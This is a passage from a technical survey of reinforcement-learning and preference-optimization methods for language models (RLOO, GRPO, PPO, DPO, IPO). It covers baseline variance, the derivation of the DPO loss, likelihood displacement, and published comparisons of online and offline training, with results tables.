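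The table leaves out the effect of covering fewer prompts. For N responses in total and m responses per prompt, Choi and colleagues show that the variance of the gradient with a fixed baseline is

(W + m × D) / N.

W is the variance between responses to the same prompt, and D is the variance between the average gradients of different prompts. A larger group reduces W by improving the baseline, but it also multiplies D. The best group size is therefore smaller when average gradients differ greatly between prompts, as they may when training mixes mathematics, code and other subjects.

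With a batch-mean baseline, differences in response length can also skew the update. Suppose half of the responses succeed in 1,000 tokens and half fail in 3,000. The advantages are 0.5 and −0.5, but if every token has equal weight in the loss, the failures have three times the total weight of the successes. FlashREINFORCE avoids this by averaging over the tokens of each response before averaging over responses. When Hu and colleagues switched a tool-use run to equal token weights, the average response grew from 2,573 to 3,947 tokens within about 150 updates, and 45% of responses reached the length limit.

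The batch mean is still much better than no baseline. In the same tool-use setting, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct reached an average accuracy of 36.2% with the batch mean. When it trained only on successful responses, as it would with rewards of 0 and 1 and no baseline, its accuracy was 9.8% and it stopped using the tool.

### The 2024 win rates on summaries and dialogue

Ahmadian and colleagues compared several of these methods on two language models from 2023, Pythia-6.9B and Llama-7B. The tasks were summarizing Reddit posts (TL;DR) and the dialogues in Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dataset (HH). GPT-4 judged responses to 1,000 test prompts. It compared summaries with the dataset's reference summaries, and dialogue responses with the ones that human labelers had preferred. These are the win rates in percent, with the average length of the Llama models' dialogue responses:

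| Method | TL;DR, Pythia | HH, Pythia | HH, Llama | Tokens, HH with Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLOO, 4 samples | 77.9 | 43.7 | 64.1 | 60.6 |
| RLOO, 2 samples | 74.2 | 47.6 | 62.2 | 58.6 |
| REINFORCE, moving average | 70.7 | 37.9 | 55.3 | 47.2 |
| Policy gradient with learned baseline | 70.4 | 36.4 | 52.3 | 39.1 |
| PPO | 67.6 | 29.2 | 32.0 | 16.5 |
| DPO | 66.6 | 39.0 | 61.9 | 104.4 |

RLOO had the highest win rate in every setting, and Ahmadian and colleagues concluded that PPO is the wrong tool for RLHF. The PPO results are weak evidence for this, especially with Llama. The PPO-trained Llama model's dialogue responses averaged only 16.5 tokens, which suggests the run was poorly tuned.

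The results for the policy gradient with a learned baseline support this suspicion. This method is PPO with λ set to 1 and without clipping or probability ratios, so it still trains a value model. These changes alone raised the win rate with Llama from 32.0% to 52.3%. Since λ = 1 is an ordinary PPO setting and clipping made little difference in the paper's ablation, better tuning could probably have closed much of the gap between PPO and RLOO.

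Length may also explain part of the ranking. With Llama, the five reinforcement-learning methods rank in the same order by win rate as by response length. Longer responses may have been more helpful, or GPT-4 may have preferred them just for their length. DPO does not fit the pattern, since its responses were by far the longest but won slightly less often than RLOO's. Ahmadian and colleagues did not check GPT-4's judgments against human ones.

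The moving average and the learned baseline are the easiest to compare directly, because both methods need only one response per prompt. Their win rates differ by at most 3 points. With 1,000 test prompts, the standard error of such a difference is about 2 points, so the value model brought no clear benefit over a single running average of all rewards. RLOO's lead over both is larger, but RLOO also generates and trains on two or four responses per prompt, so the experiment does not separate the effect of a better baseline from the effect of more data.

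Ahmadian and colleagues mention ReMax as concurrent work but did not test it. They chose RLOO because it trains on every response it generates.

### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

Huang and colleagues also ran RLOO and GRPO in the mathematics experiment that compared PPO with ReMax, with the same limit on training steps for all four methods. The first column of results averages the three larger benchmarks, GSM8K, MATH-500 and OlympiadBench:

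| Method | Average of three (%) | AMC23 (%) | Relative gradient variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 58.2 | 52.5 | 17,400 |
| ReMax | 59.3 | 45.0 | 16,300 |
| RLOO | 59.4 | 47.5 | 16,700 |
| GRPO | 59.6 | 52.5 | 14,300 |

The averages are within 1.4 points of each other, and the results on AMC23 differ by at most three problems. GRPO had a lower relative variance than RLOO, but subtracting either baseline from the reward gives the same result apart from a constant factor, which does not affect relative variance. The difference must come from the division by the standard deviation, from other settings or from chance. PPO also has a second model to update, so an equal number of steps does not guarantee equal compute.

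The equal-compute runs in which Choi and colleagues tested POISE, which reads its baseline from the policy's internal states, included two-sample RLOO and DAPO. These are the average scores over 17 benchmarks:

| Starting model | RLOO, 2 samples | DAPO, 8 samples | POISE, 2 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 56.4 | 56.8 | 58.1 |
| OLMo-3-7B-Instruct-DPO | 48.3 | 48.0 | 49.9 |

RLOO matched DAPO even though RLOO's baseline was the reward of a single response. Choi and colleagues attribute this to the larger number of prompts in each batch, which agrees with their variance formula. POISE samples as many responses per prompt as RLOO, so its lead of 1.6 to 1.7 points suggests that a more accurate baseline still helps. In a separate test on mathematics, the starting model scored 25.8, PPO with a value model as large as the policy scored 49.3, and POISE scored 50.1.

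Hu and colleagues compared a batch mean with a group mean by training DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B twice, with the same loss and the same rule for discarding stale responses. Each update used 128 responses, with one response to each of 128 problems in the batch-mean run and four to each of 32 problems in the group-mean run. Over 30 evaluations on the 2024 and 2025 AIME competitions, the batch-mean run scored an average of 0.43 percentage points higher. After update 3,000, the group-mean run scored 0.22 points higher. Both gaps are smaller than the usual change from one checkpoint to the next.

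However, the choice of problems favored the batch mean. All 1,460 training problems had initial success rates between 20% and 80%, so a baseline near 0.5 was within about 0.3 of each problem's initial rate. If the success rates were spread evenly over that range, the noise measure from the earlier table would be 0.25 for the batch mean and 0.29 for the group mean with groups of four. On problems of more varied difficulty, the group mean could have a clear advantage.

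Differences in the spread of difficulty might also explain why other comparisons contradict each other. According to the survey *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Logic-RL project found that PPO with λ = 1 clearly beat REINFORCE++ and GRPO, and that REINFORCE++ beat GRPO on nearly every measure. In *AgentGym-RL*, however, GRPO did far better than REINFORCE++. But rankings of whole algorithms also depend on tuning and on GRPO's division by the standard deviation, so neither result isolates the effect of the baseline.

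## Loss functions built on pairwise comparisons

RLOO and GRPO compare rewards, while direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the policy directly on labelers' comparisons. DPO aims to maximize the same KL-penalized expected reward as PPO-RLHF, whose updates instead use scores from a reward model.

### Deriving the DPO loss

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, start by solving for the best policy. For a single prompt, the objective is

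J = E[r(x, y)] − β × E[log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x))].

Define a new policy by reweighting the reference model:

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) × exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x).

Z(x) is the sum of π_ref(y|x) × exp(r(x, y)/β) over all responses, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

r(x, y) = β log(π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x).

If we substitute this for the reward in J, the reference model cancels and leaves

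J = β log Z(x) − β × (KL divergence of π from π*).

The first term does not depend on the policy, and the divergence is zero only when π equals π*, so π* is the best policy.

In the running example, A has a reward of 3 and B a reward of 1. Suppose the reference model gives A probability 0.4 and β is 1. The weights are 0.4 × e³ = 8.03 for A and 0.6 × e = 1.63 for B, so the best policy produces A with probability 8.03 / 9.67 = 0.83. With β at 0.1, that probability is almost 1.

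The formula is older than language models. Zeng and colleagues describe its use in models of human choice, where the penalty can represent a person's limited capacity to process information. For a language model, we cannot compute π* directly, because Z(x) sums over every possible response.

DPO avoids Z(x) by working with pairs. The Bradley-Terry model depends only on the difference between two rewards, and β log Z(x) is the same for both responses to a prompt, so it cancels. The probability that a labeler prefers y⁺ to y⁻ is therefore

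σ(β log(π*(y⁺|x) / π_ref(y⁺|x)) − β log(π*(y⁻|x) / π_ref(y⁻|x))).

Rafailov and colleagues replace the unknown π* with the policy they are training. They define an implicit reward, r̂(x, y) = β log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)), and minimize

−log σ(r̂(x, y⁺) − r̂(x, y⁻)),

averaged over the recorded pairs. This is the loss for fitting a reward model, with the implicit reward in place of the network's output. In the example, the best policy has implicit rewards of 0.73 for A and −1.27 for B. Their difference is 2, the same as the difference between the true rewards.

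### When DPO and reinforcement learning share an optimum

Minimizing the DPO loss leads to the same policy as fitting a reward model and then maximizing J if

- labelers' choices follow the Bradley-Terry model with one shared reward,
- there are enough comparisons, covering all the responses, to determine every reward difference,
- the policy can represent π*, and the reward model can represent the true reward, and
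- both methods use the same β and reference model, and training reaches the optimum.

Rafailov and colleagues prove that if the reference model gives every response a positive probability, then every reward function, after adding a suitable constant for each prompt, equals β log(π/π_ref) for some policy π. The change of variables therefore does not itself rule out any preferences.

The other conditions rarely hold exactly. If preferences do not follow the Bradley-Terry model, *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) shows that DPO still has a unique best policy, although it generally has no closed-form solution. That policy can depend on which pairs are in the dataset. Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 90% of the time. If all three pairs are equally common, DPO leaves the reference model unchanged, by symmetry. If nearly all pairs compare A with B, DPO multiplies the odds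 of A against B by about 9 when β is 1.

When a policy cannot represent π* exactly, reinforcement learning and DPO approximate it differently. Reinforcement learning minimizes the divergence of π from π*, which is averaged over the policy's own responses, so errors on responses the policy never produces do not add to the loss. DPO fits the pairs in the dataset, whether or not the policy would produce those responses.

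### Comparing the two gradients

The gradient of the DPO loss for one pair is

−β × σ(r̂(x, y⁻) − r̂(x, y⁺)) × (∇log π(y⁺|x) − ∇log π(y⁻|x)).

Each update therefore adds the score of the preferred response and subtracts the score of the rejected one, with equal weight. The weight is large when the implicit reward ranks the pair wrongly and shrinks towards zero as the preferred response pulls ahead. The two gradients compare as follows:

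| | Policy gradient | DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Source of responses | The current policy | Usually a fixed set of labeled pairs |
| Weight on each score | Reward minus baseline | Plus or minus β × σ(r̂(x, y⁻) − r̂(x, y⁺)) |
| Effect of reward size | Proportional | Only through how often labelers choose each response |
| Responses needed per prompt | One, if the baseline comes from elsewhere | Two |
| Baseline | Value model, greedy reward or average reward | None |

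Reward size affects DPO much less than it affects the policy gradient. If A's reward were 11 instead of 3, the policy gradient at probability 0.4 would rise from 0.48 to 2.4. Labelers would choose A over B 99.995% of the time instead of 88%, and the average initial push from DPO would rise only from 0.38β to 0.50β. With enough labels, DPO would eventually widen the gap between A and B to match the larger reward difference. But labelers would prefer B in only about one comparison in 22,000, so a difference of 10 could not be distinguished from a somewhat smaller one with a realistic dataset.

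DPO needs no baseline because any constant added to both rewards cancels out. Rafailov and colleagues relate this to the instability of PPO. They interpret β log Z(x) as a value function of the reference model and point out that a policy gradient without this term could have high variance. In the example, β log Z(x) is 2.27, close to the minimum-variance baseline of 2.2. This closeness is partly coincidence, since β log Z(x) approaches the reference model's mean reward, 1.8, as β grows and the highest reward, 3, as β shrinks.

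### Rare good responses and old data

At the start of training the policy equals the reference model, so every implicit reward is zero and every pair has a weight of 0.5β. In the two-response example, A's score minus B's score is always 1. A pair labeled in favor of A therefore pushes the logit up by 0.5β whatever A's current probability, while the policy gradient depends heavily on that probability:

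| Probability of A | Policy gradient | DPO push from one pair labeled for A | Chance that two samples include both A and B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.48 | 0.5β | 48% |
| 0.1 | 0.18 | 0.5β | 18% |
| 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.5β | 2% |

The policy gradient falls by a factor of 24 between the first row and the last, while the gradient from a labeled pair stays the same. Their absolute sizes are not comparable, because developers choose a separate learning rate for each method.

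DPO helps with rare good responses only if the dataset contains them. In the standard procedure, developers sample both responses in each pair from the reference model. If the good response A has probability 0.01 and B is the only alternative, only about 2% of pairs would include both. The other pairs would contain two copies of the same response, which have no score difference, so the average DPO update would shrink as much as the policy gradient does. DPO works better than the policy gradient when a person or a stronger model writes the good response, or when developers search for one and store it. The policy can then train repeatedly on a response that it would almost never produce itself.

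Old pairs also do not bias DPO the way old samples bias the policy gradient, because the probability that a labeler prefers A to B does not depend on which model wrote them. If the conditions for a shared optimum hold, pairs from any source with full coverage lead to π*.

A fixed dataset covers a tiny fraction of possible responses. Once the policy ranks the recorded pairs correctly by a wide margin, their weights become small and the policy learns little more from them, even if it has begun to write bad responses of a new kind. The policy's responses can also differ from those in the dataset from the start of training. For the Anthropic dialogues, Rafailov and colleagues did not have the model that wrote the responses, so they trained their reference model on the preferred responses to bring it closer to the data.

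### Why the probability of both responses can fall

The DPO loss depends on the ratio between the policy's probabilities for the two responses. If the preferred response falls from 0.4 to 0.2 and the rejected one from 0.3 to 0.05, the ratio rises from 1.3 to 4 and the loss decreases. Responses outside the pair now have the remaining 0.75 of the probability.

If every response had its own logit and the policy trained on one pair, the preferred response would always become more probable, because the update would raise its logit, lower the rejected response's and leave the others unchanged. In a neural network, the responses share parameters, so the preferred response can become less probable.

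Suppose a model answers a question with a single token, and its hidden state has one adjustable number, h, which represents agreement. Raising h by 1 adds 2 to the logit of "Yes", subtracts 2 from the logit of "No" and subtracts 3 from the logit of "Never". The model currently gives "No" probability 0.85, "Yes" 0.10 and "Never" 0.05, and the dataset contains one pair, in which "No" is preferred to "Never".

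DPO moves h in the direction −2 − (−3) = 1, towards agreement, because that lowers "Never" faster than "No". After h has risen by 1, the probabilities are 0.13 for "No", 0.86 for "Yes" and 0.003 for "Never". "No" is now 46 times as probable as "Never", up from 17 times, so the loss has fallen even though the model has switched to the opposite answer, "Yes".

A policy gradient would avoid this error. If "No" has a reward of 1 and the other tokens 0, the gradient of the expected reward with respect to h is −0.30, so training moves h away from agreement. Fresh samples include "Yes", and its low reward makes it less likely. DPO on fresh pairs would also move h in the right direction at the start, since "No" would be paired with "Yes" twice as often as with "Never".

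Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, found the same pattern in real models and named it likelihood displacement. They trained three models on questions with one-token answers, using a single prompt and a single pair in each run. These are some of the largest falls in the preferred token's probability, averaged over ten prompts:

| Model | Preferred token | Rejected token | Probability before | Probability after | Tokens that gained |
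|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | No | Never | 0.85 | 0.01 | Mostly forms of "yes" |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure | Yes | 0.98 | 0.39 | "Maybe", "No", "Never" and forms of "sure" |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes | No | 0.99 | 0.03 | Other spellings of "yes" |

The last row is harmless because the model still agrees. Each run used only one training pair, so the experiment rules out some earlier explanations, such as conflict between many pairs.

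According to Razin and colleagues, the effect is strongest when the network represents the two responses similarly. Subtracting two similar representations removes most of what they share, including what makes the preferred response probable, and the difference can point towards something unrelated or opposite. They measure this with a score for each pair. If H⁺ and H⁻ are the sums of the network's hidden states over the preferred and rejected responses, the score is

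H⁺ · H⁻ − ‖H⁺‖².

A higher score means that the model represents the two responses more similarly, and the score identified the pairs that contributed most to the displacement.

This can seriously undermine safety training. Razin and colleagues used preference pairs to train Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests, but its refusal rate on SORRY-Bench fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. Removing the pairs with high scores prevented the drop more effectively than adding a supervised loss on the preferred responses.

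### What IPO changes

Azar and colleagues proposed identity preference optimization (IPO) in 2023 to correct a different weakness of DPO. If every label for a pair of responses favors response A, the DPO loss keeps falling as the gap between the implicit rewards grows, and A's probability approaches 1 for any positive β. The KL penalty then has no effect on the final policy. Many datasets record only one label per pair, so the labels for each pair appear unanimous even when labelers would often disagree. A reward model fitted to the same labels has the same problem in principle, but training on many prompts and stopping early usually keep its reward differences finite.

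IPO sets a target for the gap. Its loss, in the form given by *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024), is

(log(π(y⁺|x) / π_ref(y⁺|x)) − log(π(y⁻|x) / π_ref(y⁻|x)) − 1/(2β))².

When the gap between the log-ratios is below 1/(2β), the update widens it. When the gap is above the target, the update narrows it again, which DPO never does for a pair labeled only one way. If a share q of the labels favors A, the best gap is (q − 0.5)/β. Starting from a reference probability of 0.4, the final probabilities of A are:

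| Labels favoring A | DPO, β = 1 | IPO, β = 1 | DPO, β = 0.1 | IPO, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 88% | 0.83 | 0.49 | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| 100% | 1.00 | 0.52 | 1.00 | 0.99 |

IPO also has a different objective from DPO. *Uncertainty-Penalized Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) presents both methods as maximizing the average of Ψ(q) minus a KL penalty, where q is the probability that a labeler prefers the policy's response to one from a comparison policy. DPO uses Ψ(q) = log(q/(1 − q)), which under the Bradley-Terry model turns q back into a reward difference and grows without limit as q approaches 1. IPO uses q itself, which never exceeds 1.

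IPO thus does not rely on the Bradley-Terry assumption, and the survey *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) describes a small synthetic experiment in which IPO avoided DPO's overfitting. But if DPO's assumptions hold, IPO does not find the policy with the highest KL-penalized reward. In the example with β at 1 and 88% of labels favoring A, that policy gives A a probability of 0.83, while IPO's policy gives it 0.49.

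The target also does not guarantee that the policy ranks the pair correctly. If the reference model gives A a probability of 0.1 and β is 1, IPO raises that probability to at most 0.155, so B remains far more probable. A smaller β would fix the ranking by raising the target, but it would allow more drift everywhere else.

IPO also allows both probabilities to fall. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) argues that both losses control only the ratio between the two responses' probabilities and do not keep each probability close to the reference model's. Razin and colleagues repeated their one-token experiments with IPO and found similar falls.

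### Two-sample RLOO in pairwise form

Reinforcement learning can also produce pairwise updates. Write r₁ and r₂ for the rewards of two responses and s₁ and s₂ for their scores. The two-sample RLOO estimate is

½ × [(r₁ − r₂) × s₁ + (r₂ − r₁) × s₂] = ½ × (r₁ − r₂) × (s₁ − s₂).

Two-sample RLOO multiplies half the difference in rewards by the difference in scores. For larger groups, RLOO averages this product over all pairs. If the labeler prefers the response with the higher reward, DPO and RLOO update along the same difference in scores for the same two responses, but DPO weights it by β × σ(r̂(x, y⁻) − r̂(x, y⁺)) instead of half the reward difference.

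GRPO has a similar form when a program grades answers as right or wrong. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, show that without clipping or the KL penalty, its update for a prompt equals the difference between the average scores of the correct and incorrect responses, multiplied by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. *Agentic Multi-Turn Reasoning* (2026) proves, under similar conditions, that the GRPO and DPO gradients both combine differences between correct and incorrect responses and differ only in the positive weights on those differences.

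In *It Takes Two*, Wu, Ma and colleagues (2025) use this connection to argue that GRPO works because it contrasts good and bad responses, and that it does not need large groups to estimate advantages accurately. They report that GRPO with two responses per prompt retained 98.1% of the performance of GRPO with 16, while using 12.5% of the responses and 21% of the training time.

The paper's subtitle, "Your GRPO Is Secretly DPO", overstates the mathematical result. With two responses and right-or-wrong rewards, if the first response is correct and the second is wrong, GRPO's advantages are 1 and −1 and its update is ½ × (s₁ − s₂). This is two-sample RLOO, an ordinary unbiased policy gradient. Unlike DPO, it has no reference model unless developers add a KL penalty, and its weight on such pairs never shrinks.

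That constant weight would be risky with fixed pairs. Rafailov and colleagues found that DPO without the shrinking weight could make the model degenerate. With fresh samples, a similar shrinking happens because the policy produces fewer wrong answers as it learns to solve a problem, so mixed pairs become rare.

Two-response GRPO also has a different objective from GRPO with large groups. Dividing by the standard deviation scales every mixed pair equally, so it no longer gives extra weight to problems with very high or low success rates. The average update follows the gradient of the plain success rate. The similar scores in *It Takes Two* therefore suggest that neither accurate baselines nor this reweighting mattered much in those experiments.

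Small groups may be less suitable for hard problems. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends pairs mainly for problems that the policy solves 30% to 70% of the time, because two attempts at a harder problem often both fail. At a 5% success rate, about 90% of pairs have identical grades. Bay and Yearick estimate that even among groups of eight, 44% would have identical grades on Big-Math, a set of 215,608 problems with recorded success rates.

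Pairs waste more prompts than larger groups do, but not necessarily more responses. For problems with a 5% success rate, sixteen responses can form one group for a single problem or eight pairs for eight problems. The chance of getting mixed grades in the group, or in at least one of the pairs, is about 55% either way.

*Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025) tested groups of 4, 8, 16 and 32 responses on models with 7 billion parameters. Larger groups learned more from the same number of distinct training samples but used more compute on each. Small groups performed better when the compute budget was low, and large groups when it was high. The experiment did not include groups of two, so it does not directly contradict *It Takes Two*, but it makes it less plausible that two responses are enough in general.

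### Pairwise updates that use the size of the reward

Adding the KL penalty to two-sample RLOO makes it suitable for fixed data. The penalized reward of a response is r(x, y) − r̂(x, y), so the update becomes

½ × [(r₁ − r₂) − (r̂₁ − r̂₂)] × (s₁ − s₂).

The weight is zero when the implicit rewards differ by as much as the true rewards do. If this holds for every pair, the policy is π*. In the example with β = 1, the weight starts at 1, when A has probability 0.4, and reaches zero when that probability is 0.83. The responses can come from any policy, as long as the pairs cover all of them.

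We can also derive this update from the squared loss [(r₁ − r₂) − (r̂₁ − r̂₂)]², whose negative gradient is the same expression times 4β. Minimizing this loss fits the policy's implicit reward differences to the measured ones. Up to a constant factor in the loss, IPO is the special case in which every labeled pair has a reward difference of ½.

Without probability ratios, a single response with an ordinary baseline would not work on old samples. At the best policy, r(x, y) − r̂(x, y) equals β log Z(x) for every response, so subtracting any other baseline leaves every response with the same nonzero weight. The gradients of the log-probabilities average to zero only over samples from the current policy, so on old samples this weight generally pushes the policy away from the optimum. Taking the difference between two responses to the same prompt cancels β log Z(x), so it does not need to be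 estimated.

Contrastive Policy Gradient, which Flet-Berliac and colleagues introduced in 2024, uses this kind of update. It can optimize any numerical reward, including one that does not come from comparisons. *Reverse Engineering Human Preferences with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses it because a judge model gave the responses discrete ratings. The paper also cites faster convergence than DPO or IPO and less sensitivity to settings than PPO as reasons, but includes no comparison of its own.

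*Pairwise Proximal Policy Optimization* (2023) stays closer to PPO by keeping its probability ratios and clipping, but trains on the difference in reward between two responses. Like the other pairwise methods, it is unaffected by a constant added to all the rewards for a prompt.

### Labels or rewards, fixed or fresh samples

Comparisons between DPO and PPO often treat "pairwise" and "offline" as the same property. They are separate choices. Developers decide whether the policy's update uses a label or the size of a reward, and also whether the responses come from a stored dataset or from the current policy:

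| Signal in the policy update | Stored responses | Fresh responses |
|---|---|---|
| Which of two responses is better | DPO, IPO | DPO or IPO with new pairs |
| Size of the reward | Contrastive Policy Gradient | REINFORCE, ReMax, RLOO, PPO |

The boundaries are not strict. PPO reuses each batch for several updates, and developers can run Contrastive Policy Gradient on fresh samples. The signal in the table is also separate from the form of human feedback, since developers usually train the reward model in PPO-RLHF on pairwise labels too.

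To run DPO on fresh samples, the software draws two responses from the current policy, has a person, reward model or judge model choose between them, makes a DPO update, and repeats. If all the conditions for a shared optimum hold, the new pairs do not change the best policy. They help when those conditions fail, because the labels cover responses that the policy now produces, including any that gained probability by accident. However, training must again wait for generation and labeling. Rare good responses are also hard to find, as with any method that relies on the policy's own samples.

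If software labels the new pairs by always marking the response with the higher reward-model score as preferred, a reward difference of 0.01 produces the same label as a difference of 5. Every label for a given pair then agrees, and DPO ignores the KL penalty in that case. Drawing the label at random with the Bradley-Terry probability preserves the intended optimum but adds noise. Two-sample RLOO avoids both problems by using the reward difference directly.

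Fresh samples also change IPO's objective. According to *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks*, the online version is equivalent to Nash-MD, a method from game theory. Such methods are designed to find a policy that no other policy would beat in more than half of comparisons, apart from the effect of the KL penalty. This target makes sense even when preferences are circular and no single reward can describe them.

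An experiment that compares PPO with DPO on stored pairs changes both the training signal and the source of the responses, so either could explain a difference in the results. Running DPO on both stored and fresh pairs with the same labeler would isolate the effect of fresh samples. Comparing DPO on fresh pairs with two-sample RLOO, using the same reward model and KL penalty, would come close to isolating the effect of reward size.

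## Experiments that compare policy gradients with pairwise losses

Early comparisons of DPO with policy gradients gave conflicting results. DPO did worse than PPO and ReMax in the ReMax paper, but in experiments by Ahmadian and colleagues it beat PPO on dialogue by a wide margin and lost only to other policy-gradient methods. Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, note that ChatGPT and Claude were trained with PPO, while many of the best results on academic benchmarks came from DPO.

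Later studies used the same starting model and labels for both policy gradients and pairwise losses. Others isolated the effect of fresh samples by applying the same pairwise loss to stored and fresh responses.

### PPO and DPO with the same labels

Xu and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B on Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dataset, with β at 0.1 for both methods. They also ran iterative DPO, which generates new responses, labels them with a learned reward model and trains on the resulting pairs. A separate reward model, which neither method used in training, gave these average scores:

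| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 0.532 |
| DPO | 0.611 |
| Iterative DPO | 0.678 |
| PPO | 0.718 |

Training on self-generated pairs closed almost two-thirds of the gap between DPO and PPO. When GPT-4 compared responses to 100 prompts, it preferred PPO's 42 times and DPO's 30 times, with 28 ties, a lead of only about 1.4 standard errors. Human evaluators preferred PPO to DPO by 45% to 29%, but to iterative DPO by only 38% to 33%. PPO also had some advantages in training. It went through the prompts five times, with new responses each time, while DPO went through its pairs twice. PPO's reference model also gradually moved toward the policy, which let the policy move further from its starting point for the same penalty.

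A second experiment used labels that put safety ahead of helpfulness. Starting from a model fine-tuned on general instructions, DPO produced safe responses 55.4% of the time, compared with 99.5% for PPO. Fine-tuning the starting model on safe responses from the preference dataset raised DPO's rate to 71.8%. Removing pairs whose two responses had the same safety label raised it further, to 95.8%. Iterative DPO reached 99.9% after four rounds, but it scored −2.96 for helpfulness, compared with 1.69 for PPO, on a scale where a publicly released model scores zero.

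The gap was largest on programming problems, where Xu and colleagues ran each program against test cases to decide whether it was correct. They report the percentage of problems that a model solves with at least one of five programs. These are the results on APPS, a set of programming problems at three levels of difficulty, for a CodeLlama model with 34 billion parameters:

| Method | Introductory | Interview | Competition |
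|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 38.6 | 10.1 | 3.9 |
| Iterative DPO | 34.2 | 9.3 | 3.7 |
| PPO with batches of 64 | 18.0 | 2.4 | 1.1 |
| … plus advantage normalization | 38.1 | 11.4 | 4.6 |
| … plus larger batches | 42.3 | 14.6 | 7.5 |
| … plus a moving reference model | 44.4 | 18.0 | 9.1 |

Tuning moved PPO from well below iterative DPO to well above it. The benefit also depended on model size. With 7 billion parameters, even tuned PPO solved slightly fewer introductory problems than the supervised model, 29.4% compared with 30.0%.

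However, PPO learned from far more test results than iterative DPO. In each of 16 passes over the problems, PPO tested new programs from the model being trained, so the results reflected the model's current mistakes. Iterative DPO learned from five programs per problem, all sampled from the base model, plus a correct solution from the dataset whenever all five failed.

On CodeContests, a harder set of programming problems, a model trained with DPO on correct and incorrect programs from the dataset solved no problems, and many of the programs it wrote were meaningless fragments. The supervised model solved 15.2% and PPO 22.4%. A score of zero means that training broke the model, so we can infer little from this result about how well DPO can work on code. The failure is consistent with DPO's sensitivity to unfamiliar data. When Xu and colleagues started from a pretrained 13-billion-parameter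 model instead of one fine-tuned on similar programs, DPO's average on APPS fell from 12.8% to 0.24%, while PPO's fell only from 15.1% to 13.8%.

Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, ran a broader comparison and found a much smaller gap. They started from TÜLU 2 13B, a fine-tuned version of Llama 2, and used five preference datasets of at most 60,908 pairs each. DPO trained on the pairs directly. PPO used a reward model fitted to the same pairs and generated responses to the same prompts. The researchers tuned both methods in pilot experiments. These are the average scores on 11 benchmarks:

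| Preference data | DPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| StackExchange | 56.7 | 57.3 |
| Chatbot Arena (2023) | 54.7 | 55.9 |
| Helpful and Harmless | 57.8 | 57.9 |
| Nectar | 58.4 | 58.7 |
| UltraFeedback | 61.0 | 62.2 |

PPO's average lead over DPO is 0.7 points, which Ivison and colleagues found to be statistically significant. PPO scored higher on coding with all five datasets, by 2.9 points on average, but 2.5 points lower on truthfulness. Its average lead of 2.3 points on safety comes entirely from the Chatbot Arena data, where PPO scored 79.4 and DPO scored 67.3. With the other four datasets, PPO's average safety score was slightly lower than DPO's.

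The choice of data affected scores far more than the choice of algorithm. DPO's average score ranged from 51.5 to 61.0 across 14 datasets. This weakens the practical case for PPO, because the study did not equalize compute, and generating responses took more than 95% of PPO's training time. A developer could use DPO and put the saved resources into better preference data.

### The same pairwise loss on stored and fresh responses

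In *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) kept the loss fixed and changed only the source of the responses. They used IPO, the pairwise loss that sets a target for the gap between two responses. In place of human judgment, they used a preference model with 11 billion parameters, which they call the golden model, to relabel the pairs in four public datasets.

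The offline version of IPO trained a policy with 770 million parameters on these pairs. For the online version, the researchers first trained a preference model of the same size on the golden labels, then used this smaller model to label pairs of responses from the current policy. They evaluated the finished policies by using the golden model to compare their responses with those of a fixed, strong policy.

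Online IPO reached a higher peak win rate than offline IPO on all four tasks, with the largest leads on summarization and helpfulness. It also generally did better at the same KL divergence from the starting model. Tang and colleagues tried several learning rates, penalty weights and training lengths for offline IPO but only one configuration for online IPO, so unequal tuning is unlikely to explain the online version's lead.

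They then saved all the pairs from an online run, shuffled them, and trained a new policy on them offline. In the original order, these pairs would have reproduced the online run exactly. Training on them in random order did little better than ordinary offline training, even though the prompts, responses and labels were the same as in the online run. Chat Arena was probably an exception, because training on the shuffled pairs came much closer to the online results there. Performance stayed constant with a small amount of shuffling and fell significantly only as the shuffling increased, which is consistent with the idea that responses need only be nearly current.

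Tang and colleagues also generated new pairs from the final online policy, which had a high win rate, and trained the starting model on them offline. This improved the starting model only slightly. Pairs sampled near the starting model were more useful. One plausible reason is that learning to rank two excellent responses barely improves a policy that would almost never write either of them.

This experiment did not use a policy gradient, so it cannot show that PPO is better than online IPO. The policies were also small, and the evaluation prompts came from the training set. IPO's objective also changes when the pairs come from the current policy, so part of the gap may arise because the online version optimizes toward a different policy. However, Tang and colleagues found a similar gap with larger policies and with other losses, including one that does not contrast two responses.

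Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) did the equivalent experiment with DPO in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*. They trained Pythia models to summarize Reddit posts. For online DPO, they sampled 25 summaries per post from the model, ranked them with a reward model, and paired the best with the worst. They trained the reward model from the same starting checkpoint and on the same data as offline DPO. Online and offline DPO used the same settings and number of updates.

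GPT-4o preferred the summaries from online DPO in runs with three random seeds. Online DPO also improved a policy already trained with offline DPO, and improved it more than a second pass over the stored pairs did. This required no new human labels, so the reward model must have contained useful information that offline DPO had not transferred to the policy.

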